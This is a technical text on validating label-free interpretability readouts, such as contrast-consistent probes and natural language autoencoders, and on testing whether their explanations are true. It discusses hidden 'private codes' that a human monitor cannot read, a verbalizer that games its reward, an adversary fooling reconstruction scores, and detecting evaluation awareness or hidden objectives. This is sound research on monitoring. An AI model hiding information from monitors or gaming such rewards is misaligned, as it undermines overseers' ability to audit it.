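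CCS works if the target model represents truth along a prominent direction and truth is the most prominent property that changes between the two halves of a pair. SAEs also rely on an assumption that may not hold. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, classical results guarantee that a method of this kind can recover the true dictionary when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but the directions inside language models probably aren't. Some researchers now retrain the language model together with the SAE to make the directions perpendicular. This improves recovery, but the resulting dictionary describes the retrained model rather than the original.

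### Listing what else would satisfy the objective

A validator can carry out the same analysis for any label-free readout before fitting it:

1. Write the objective as a formula and look for changes to the output that leave its value the same. For CCS with the corrected confidence term, one such change is to reverse the answers to any subset of the questions.
2. List the properties of the data that could satisfy the objective in place of the intended one. For a set of factual questions, these might include the subject matter, how likely the wording is, whether the answer is pleasant, what a typical person would say, and any opinion expressed in the prompt.
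3. Label each question for the properties that are visible in the text, and calculate how often each one matches the readout's answers. Because the sign is arbitrary, a match of 10 percent is as suspicious as one of 90 percent.
4. Record every choice that relied on labels, including the sign, the layer, the prompt and the balance of the training set.

In the example with four questions, the third step would expose the animal probe immediately, since its answers match the animal column in every row. Other properties are harder to check. What a typical person would say is not visible in the text, and on well-known facts it nearly always matches the truth, so it has to stay on the list until the validator finds questions on which the two differ.

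## What good reconstruction shows in natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction to the method, reports that the explanations of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) become more informative as it gets better at rebuilding activations from them. However, an explanation that produces a good reconstruction may still be partly false. As with CCS, we can examine this by asking which changes to the output leave the objective almost unchanged. For an NLA, this means asking how much of an explanation can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

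### Building and training an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the usual token vector at one position in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model in the main evaluations. It reads only the explanation. A learned linear map with an added constant then converts the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

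Write $h$ for the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ for the explanation, $\hat h(z)$ for the reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the mean activation. The training loss and the reported score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the mean.

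Training cannot start from unmodified copies, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. For a text on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's description begins with the need to complete the name of the dynasty. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer at first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about the target model.

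In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes explanations of an activation and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 this way.

Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the text to be readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers came to write garbled text while FVE kept rising. The researchers also add a penalty, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes as a measure of how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. An NLA's fluency comes from the warm start and this penalty, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

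### Tests for hidden codes

Two models trained together could develop a code, such as odd word choices that the reconstructor can interpret but a person cannot. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences caused large drops, but those rewrites remove information along with any code.

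Tests on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, support the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an outside model to paraphrase the explanations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as swapping in the explanation of a different conversation would have. However, one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25 percent as far, and nothing in the wording predicted which ones would. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) hid words instead. The reconstruction score kept 85 percent of its value without function words such as "the", but only 4 percent without content words.

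These results suggest that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text. They don't rule out every code, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the claims. If the pair has come to use "mirror" as a signal for something else in the activation, a paraphrase will still mention a mirror, and the score probably won't drop much.

### Which claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often explanations are right by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text. About 64 percent of claims about the theme were right, as were 28 percent of claims that named a person or other entity and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, an explanation of a text about a royal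 dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran a similar check on four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Yet a judge model that read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of these end much like "Grizzell", which suggests how a false claim can still help the reconstructor.

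Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that further training might reduce false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, the rate rose. They combined the rate of unsupported claims and a count of writing defects into an index, which correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. A rising FVE is therefore not evidence of rising accuracy. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, because any two quantities that climb during the same training run will correlate.

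Recurrence across nearby tokens is a better sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so the repetitions aren't independent evidence.

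The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and reconstructed the activation each time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both differences were averages over noisy results, so within an individual explanation, the change in error was only weak evidence of whether a particular claim was true.

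### Starting from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true claims, an NLA that starts from false descriptions could improve only if training removed them. Lek and colleagues cite a study of the warm start that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers first added an irrelevant sentence to the end of every one of Claude's descriptions, declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 steps, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6 percent did. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit, since words that don't vary with the activation take up room that the verbalizer could use to improve the reconstruction.

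False claims were much more durable. The researchers asked Claude for related but wrong descriptions of each text. When a text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model later checked the NLAs' claims against 1,000 new texts, and the researchers called a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

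| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with nearly the same FVE, although one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the normal NLA less accurate and the false one only slightly more accurate.

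The researchers offer two explanations. First, a few true words may be enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the last token matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way. If texts about crafts tend to produce one kind of invention and texts about sport another, the reconstructor can learn to infer the text from the invention.

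The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents, and even the model's normal NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6. The result still shows that a high FVE does not guarantee true claims, since one counterexample is enough. It is weaker evidence about how often a high FVE and false claims will occur together in larger models.

### Changing one claim at a time

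FVE averages over many activations and over everything in each explanation. Dingeto looks at single claims instead. The first step is to rescale the similarity between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

Here $f$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations, so $\tilde r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match in direction. An editing model then changes one claim $c$ in the explanation $z$ to an alternative and leaves everything else alone, which gives a new text $z_{\neg c}$. The grounding of the claim is the resulting drop in the score:

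$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold. Explanations from the released Qwen NLA scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims in them, 4.2 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 percent at 0.05 and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

The figure of about 2 percent is a lower bound because the reconstruction responds weakly to small changes. In a control using topics the activations were known to encode, a related procedure recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. Denamganaï's measurements help explain this. The reconstruction misses the true activation by about 22 degrees on average, and changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these angles as lengths on a flat surface, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new error of $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2}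 \approx 22.06$ degrees, an increase of 0.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same increase for explanations with one false claim. Substituting another conversation's explanation increased the error by almost 24 degrees.

Careless edits bias the test in the other direction. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68 percent of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The published figures come from a different model, whose edits were valid 99 percent of the time.

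A claim may also lack grounding because the activation does not contain the fact. Linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6 percent of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18 percent for the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing specifics were not in the activations.

### False wording that the reconstructor relies on

On real text, nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on stories that followed a template. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where the NLA reads the activation, and an activity and a discovery after it. The activation cannot contain the last two, because the model has not read them yet.

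In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and would go on to paint and find a shell. This description had a reconstruction score of 0.94. The table shows what happened to that score when Dingeto changed each word, with a threshold of 0.05.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | True but not grounded |
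| market | No | 0.10 | False but grounded |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | False but grounded |
| paint | No | 0.14 | False but grounded |
| shell | No | 0.00 | False and not grounded |

The largest drop came from "paint", a claim about an event the model had not yet read about. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were using the word as a signal for something else. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five runs with standard training.

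To test whether the code was private, Dingeto scored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of claims in the affected positions that were grounded fell from between 53 and 89 percent with the original reconstructor to between 8 and 23 percent with the second. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not just the result of a weaker reconstructor.

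This swap can expose codes that a paraphrase would leave intact, so it would be a useful addition to the tests on Claude's NLAs, where the little evidence of hidden codes comes from rewriting the text. However, the experiment used stories with a tiny vocabulary and a model with only eight layers, so it shows that standard training can produce private codes but not how common they are in practice. Dingeto attributes the released Qwen NLA's high score to the general subject of the text rather than a code.

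### Changing the training

To reduce ungrounded claims, Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for grounded ones. The reward rose, but the verbalizer's results on the separate claim-by-claim test did not improve. It had raised the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences.

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, trains the target model itself. Small linear predictors read one of its layers during training and try to recover chosen content, such as the place and the object in a story. Their loss is added to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

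$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the model must keep that content readable. In the story models, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. For Mia's story, the new explanation mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by more than 0.3.

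The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. The NLA's claims about chosen words were true 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A fresh probe on the same activations was much more reliable, ranking the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965. An attacker also altered explanations to contain false words while keeping the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87 percent of the usual penalty for a false word, but the probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.952.

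RECAP helps only with content that someone has chosen in advance and can compute from outside the model. Nobody has the target values that the predictors would need for a state such as the model suspecting that it is being tested. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Dingeto found that changing the stored content hardly affected the model's behaviour, so a model doesn't necessarily use the content that can be read from it.

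Lek and colleagues change the NLA's objective instead. They point out that the reconstructor has to output a single guess, so its best possible loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that correctly narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of left and right is zero. Any guess of length 1 then has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation, so the verbalizer gets no reward for being correct.

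Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal now helps the reconstructor. Across three models, 61 to 73 percent of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84 percent for NLAs that the researchers trained in the standard way. The explanations remained about equally useful for prediction.

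### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from the reconstruction objective. To make reconstruction possible, an explanation only has to identify the activation, so it can be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

An explanation of an internal state might have two parts. One names the vocabulary that activates the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other gives the state's purpose, which is to make bad news sound gentler. The vocabulary may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, deleting the stated purpose would leave the score the same. Replacing it with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction. A true description and a false one that led to the same vector would score equally well. An explanation could therefore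 be excellent for finding the state but wrong about its purpose.

They apply this interpretation to the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which related false claims helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. That difference should not appear if the score measured truth. On this interpretation, true claims help most because they are usually closest to the content of the text. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test any claims about what the model was doing.

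One objection is that researchers can change the model's behaviour in the expected way by changing a word in an explanation and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence then comes from the model's behaviour and not from the reconstruction score.

Denamganaï directly compares identifying an activation with describing it. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to see which of the candidate explanations produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation. When the alternatives described other conversations, the right explanation produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original did so in only 60.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 47.1 to 72.8 that includes chance. The altered copies also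 worked as well as the originals for picking the right activation out of a set of 40, with success rates of 94.9 and 95.0 percent respectively.

The 60.2 percent figure may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, the test compared two false claims, and a result near 50 percent would not mean that the reconstructor had failed. Even so, the perfect identification result doesn't show that individual claims are true. The test also altered only claims about the conversation, so we can't tell from it how reconstruction responds to claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

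### Reading for themes and confirming elsewhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations for recurring themes, form hypotheses from them, and then look for other evidence. They don't treat reconstruction as proof of a claim, so NLA users have a good reply to much of this criticism.

In the best example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. The explanations did not have to be accurate in every detail to be useful, because the faulty data confirmed the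 lead they gave.

Šekrst and Geld answer that this approach works best where it is least needed. Unusual behaviour can often be traced by other means, but there is no record against which to check a claim that a production model has a hidden objective or suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that NLA measures of evaluation awareness change as expected when the situation changes, and that NLAs help to expose a hidden objective planted in a model. Šekrst and Geld accept that, according to the first result, some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they deny that this shows the state is a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way.

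Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different uses. An NLA that gets many details wrong can still be valuable for deciding where to look next, since a wrong lead wastes only the time spent following it. An audit report that cites an explanation as evidence needs support for the particular claim it cites. Reading for themes is not enough to support that claim, because a theme is often the part of an explanation that anyone could have guessed from the text.

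### An audit for individual claims

A validator can combine these tests into a procedure for one explanation:

1. Check the FVE on text similar to the case at hand. A low value is a reason to distrust the explanation, but a high value is not a reason to accept its claims.
2. Split the explanation into single claims. Following Šekrst and Geld, keep claims about the input text separate from claims about what the model is doing or why.
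3. Check every claim about the text against the text, and report the error rate separately for themes, entities and details.
4. Generate explanations for about ten neighbouring tokens and count how many contain each claim.
5. Change one claim at a time, confirm that the edit altered nothing else, and measure the drop in the reconstruction score. Make some edits of the same size that keep the meaning, to see how large a drop occurs by chance.
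6. Repeat the previous step with a reconstructor that has not trained with this verbalizer.

For claims about the text, the results can be read as follows.

| True of the text? | Drop with the original reconstructor | Drop with the independent reconstructor | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The explanation conveys this content from the activation |
| Yes | No | No | A lucky guess, or a real reading that the test was too insensitive to detect |
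| No | Yes | No | A private code |
| No | Yes | Yes | A wrong detail that is close enough to the real content to help |
| No | No | No | An invention that plays no part in the reconstruction |

Step 5 takes the most work because a model has to write and check an edit for every claim. Dingeto instead replaced the words of each claim with neutral filler and measured the score again, which took less work and agreed almost perfectly with the full test.

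Suppose the explanation also claims that "the model suspects that this is a test". The text cannot show whether this is true, so the first column of the table stays empty. If changing the claim does not affect the reconstruction under either reconstructor, the score provides no support for the claim, and the validator should record it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, Šekrst and Geld suggest using the difference to steer the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Until that check is done, the claim remains a hypothesis, and they recommend reporting it with the error rate from step 3 as a minimum estimate of how often such claims are wrong. For example, if three quarters of the checkable claims are false, a reader should start by assuming that an uncheckable claim has at least a 75% chance of being false.

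## Adding a competing feature to see which one the readout follows

In most datasets, the intended property occurs together with others, so a good score does not show which one a readout follows. Adding a competing property to randomly chosen texts separates it from the intended one. When researchers added irrelevant words or invented opinions in this way, label-free probes often followed these additions.

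### How to run the test

For a readout fitted to contrast pairs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a competing feature with two versions that should make no difference to the intended state, such as two irrelevant words.
2. Toss a coin for each question to decide which version it gets, and record the result. Give both halves of a contrast pair the same version.
3. Fit the readout again on the changed texts, from several random starting points.
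4. Calculate how often its answers match the coin tosses and, if there is an answer key, how often they match the key.
5. Train a probe on the same activations with labels from the key. If it still recovers the answers to held-out questions, the activations still contain them.

The test needs no labels of the hidden state because the validator chooses the values of the competing feature. Suppose a readout should show whether the model takes a film review to be positive, and the validator tosses a coin for each review to decide what to add to it. The tosses have nothing to do with the reviews, so a readout of the model's view should match about half of them. With 400 reviews, chance would rarely push the match below 45 or above 55 percent. A match of 70 percent, or of 30 percent if the readout's sign is reversed, therefore shows that the readout responds to the addition. The argument fails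 only if the addition changes the model's view of the review. An irrelevant word is unlikely to do that, but an expert's opinion might.

An answer key also shows what the readout has lost. The toss and the correct answer agree on about half of the questions, and there the readout matches both or neither. On the other half they differ, so it matches exactly one. If $a$ is the share of correct answers it matches, $b$ the share of tosses, and $m$ the share of all questions on which it matches both, then

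$$a + b = 2m + \tfrac{1}{2} \le \tfrac{3}{2}$$

because $m$ cannot exceed one half. A readout that matches every toss must therefore score about 50 percent on the answer key.

| Match with the answer key | Match with the added feature | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | The readout follows the answers and ignores the addition |
| 50% | 100% | It follows the addition |
| 75% | 75% | It follows the answers on some questions and the addition on others |
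| 50% | 50% | It follows neither, or a combination of the two |

The last row includes a readout that outputs "yes" exactly when the toss and the correct answer agree. It depends entirely on both but matches each only half the time, so a validator should also score the readout against their combination.

Refitting tests the method, so a failure does not prove that a readout already fitted to the original texts was following the wrong property. To test an existing readout, a validator can leave it unchanged, run it on both versions of each question and count how often its answer changes. This is also more practical for readouts that take a lot of compute to train, such as NLAs.

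### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The word came at the end of each text, after a sentiment, as in "the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana". They took activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and fitted CCS and two other label-free methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts' activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

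On the original reviews, all three methods classified the sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the 50 CCS runs did so with 100 percent accuracy. Other CCS runs did not, although the runs differed only in their random starting values. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would have hidden this difference between runs.

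A probe trained with labels still recovered the sentiment, but Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, so this is weak evidence that the information was still there. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It replicated the experiment on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and tested on held-out reviews. A probe trained with labels reached 94 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for CCS and 51 percent for PCA, so the activations still contained the sentiment but the label-free methods missed it.

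The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, a collection of short texts sorted by topic, PCA and k-means still did well at finding Chinchilla's representation of the right topic, while CCS found the topic in some runs and the words in others. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected on all the datasets.

### A stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next used an opinion as the competing feature, because real texts seldom end in "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." They followed each review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended the text with "I think it is" and either "positive" or "negative". The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the sentiment of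 the review.

For T5-FLAN-XXL, mentioning her opinion once had no clear effect, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the opinion enough times (they tested zero to seven repetitions). A readout that ignores a weak form of a competing feature may therefore follow a stronger form.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting something other than Alice's opinion. The final word repeats the word in Alice's sentence in only one half of each pair, so a probe that only detects whether the two words are the same would give opposite answers to the two halves and match Alice every time. A validator could test this by expressing her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved this film". Everyone in the prompt also copies Alice, which gives the speaker a reason to agree with her, so a probe that tracks the more likely ending would follow her too. Under any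 of these explanations, the probe no longer reads the sentiment of the review.

CCS failed differently on Mistral-7B, where Laurito and colleagues found that its accuracy on sentiment averaged 56 percent but only a few probes followed Alice. A drop in accuracy on the intended property therefore does not show what the readout follows instead, which is why step 4 calculates both scores.

### An implied opinion

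Alice's opinion can also influence a probe when the prompt doesn't state her opinion on the current question. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla texts from DBpedia, each with two possible topics, after three worked examples answered by Alice. In the changed version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to set each probe's sign, so they could see whether the probe went wrong specifically on companies.

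Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying the other topics well. PCA and k-means stayed accurate throughout. Word matching cannot explain this result, because Alice has not yet given an opinion on the final text. But the final line, 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', is a claim about Alice. If she avoids saying "company", the line with her wrong answer is true, so a probe that follows her may be tracking truth. An ending such as "The topic is choice 1" would have made the result easier to interpret.

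Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. On Mistral-7B, PCA identified the correct topic for every company text. Alice's example still reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers on companies from 96 to 39 percent. The researchers think the smaller model probably does not represent her implied opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does.

### Changes of wording

Farquhar and colleagues also tried three prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt first asked for careful answers about the real world, and the "professor" prompt attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were more accurate with either longer prompt than with the default prompt, although all three asked about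 the same facts. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they instead used CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. The table gives accuracy (%) on Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

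The labelled probe did equally well with every prompt, so the activations contained the answers each time. The wording affected how easily the label-free methods found them. Without labels, a validator couldn't tell which prompt was best, but could still see that the probes disagreed.

### Features found in real data

Canavan and colleagues used more realistic competing features. They took school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched a randomly chosen solution. In another, one solution had extra or different punctuation, and in a third, one solution was in the past or future tense. They tested several methods, including CCS, PCA and methods that prompt the model for an answer.

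Adding the professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation changes and within 2 points with the tense changes. Canavan and colleagues suggest that opinions are more prominent to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more than tense. However, they inferred this order from the accuracy losses, so it cannot independently explain them.

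Some datasets already contain two uncorrelated properties, so there is no need to add a competing feature. LIAR, a set of political claims, has labels for factual correctness and for political leaning. All the methods found leaning when the prompt was about leaning. When it was about factual correctness, all except ensembles of PCA probes still followed leaning more closely. This may be partly because leaning is visible in the text, whereas judging correctness requires knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have.

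On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the researchers asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Every method except one based on prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. So a readout may not follow the intended property even when the prompt names it.

### Training data with few or no positive cases

Canavan and colleagues tested methods for separating safe from malicious computer scripts. When 99 or 100 percent of the training scripts were safe, the only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing numbers. It reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

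In a summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues partly blame prominent features such as length. According to the full paper, safe and malicious scripts have similar lengths. Both can be true, because length can vary a lot between scripts without differing between the two classes, which makes it a competing feature.

The results on mathematics were less uniform. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected from the effect of normalisation. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which leaves the probe some variation to use.

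### Questions with no factual answer

A readout may also give confident answers when there is nothing to know. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good truth score should be high or low for the mathematics and close to the middle for the opinions. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

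where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for the scores on political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The result is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution.

Every method without access to the correct labels scored below 0.6, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores vary at least two thirds as much as the mathematics scores. CCS mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. A method that repeatedly showed the model its own earlier answers as examples ended up classifying all politically liberal statements as correct. The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and it makes the difference between the two sources unusually easy to find. Still, adding unanswerable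 questions is an easy check, since a validator needs no answer key to see that a readout is confident about them.

### Removing the competitor by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair based on how a word such as "Banana" can affect a contrast pair at all. The word is in both halves, so subtracting one half from the other should cancel it. But the model may represent the combination of word and ending separately, as in the discussion of XORs. Let $d_B$ be the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" activations in the "Banana" pairs, and $d_S$ the same for "Shed". The usual normalisation subtracts the average over all pairs:

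$$d_B - \frac{d_B + d_S}{2} = \frac{d_B - d_S}{2}, \qquad d_S - \frac{d_B + d_S}{2} = -\frac{d_B - d_S}{2}$$

Unless $d_B$ and $d_S$ are equal, the two groups keep differences of the same size with opposite signs. CCS and PCA can easily find this pattern.

Cluster normalisation removes it by normalising each group separately. It averages the two halves of each pair, sorts the averages into clusters, and normalises the "positive" and "negative" activations within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to the words, this subtracts $d_B$ from one group and $d_S$ from the other. Truth should have opposite effects on the two halves, which cancel in their average, so the clusters should not separate true answers from false ones.

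| Experiment on Mistral-7B | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The repair made almost no difference to the accuracies on CommonClaim under the three prompts, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. In the test with Alice's opinion, it made the probes for one model, Phi-2, less accurate. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain in their test with the professor. This may be because the professor's answer is a different number in each problem, so the activations may not cluster by which solution that answer supports. Normalising a small cluster also removes the information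 about truth, along with everything else its questions share, if they all have the same correct answer.

### Checking what happens under negation

Polarity-aware probing detects some wrong properties but does not repair the probe. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, applies CCS to pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe. Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No" ending, so there are four probabilities: $p^+$ and $p^-$ for one statement, and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ for its opposite. Two measures compare them:

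$$\text{CI} = p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-$$

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p^+ - \bar p^-)^2 + (p^- - \bar p^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(p^+ - \bar p^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar p^- - p^-)$$

The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency (PC) is near 0 when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other, and negative when the two endings favour different statements.

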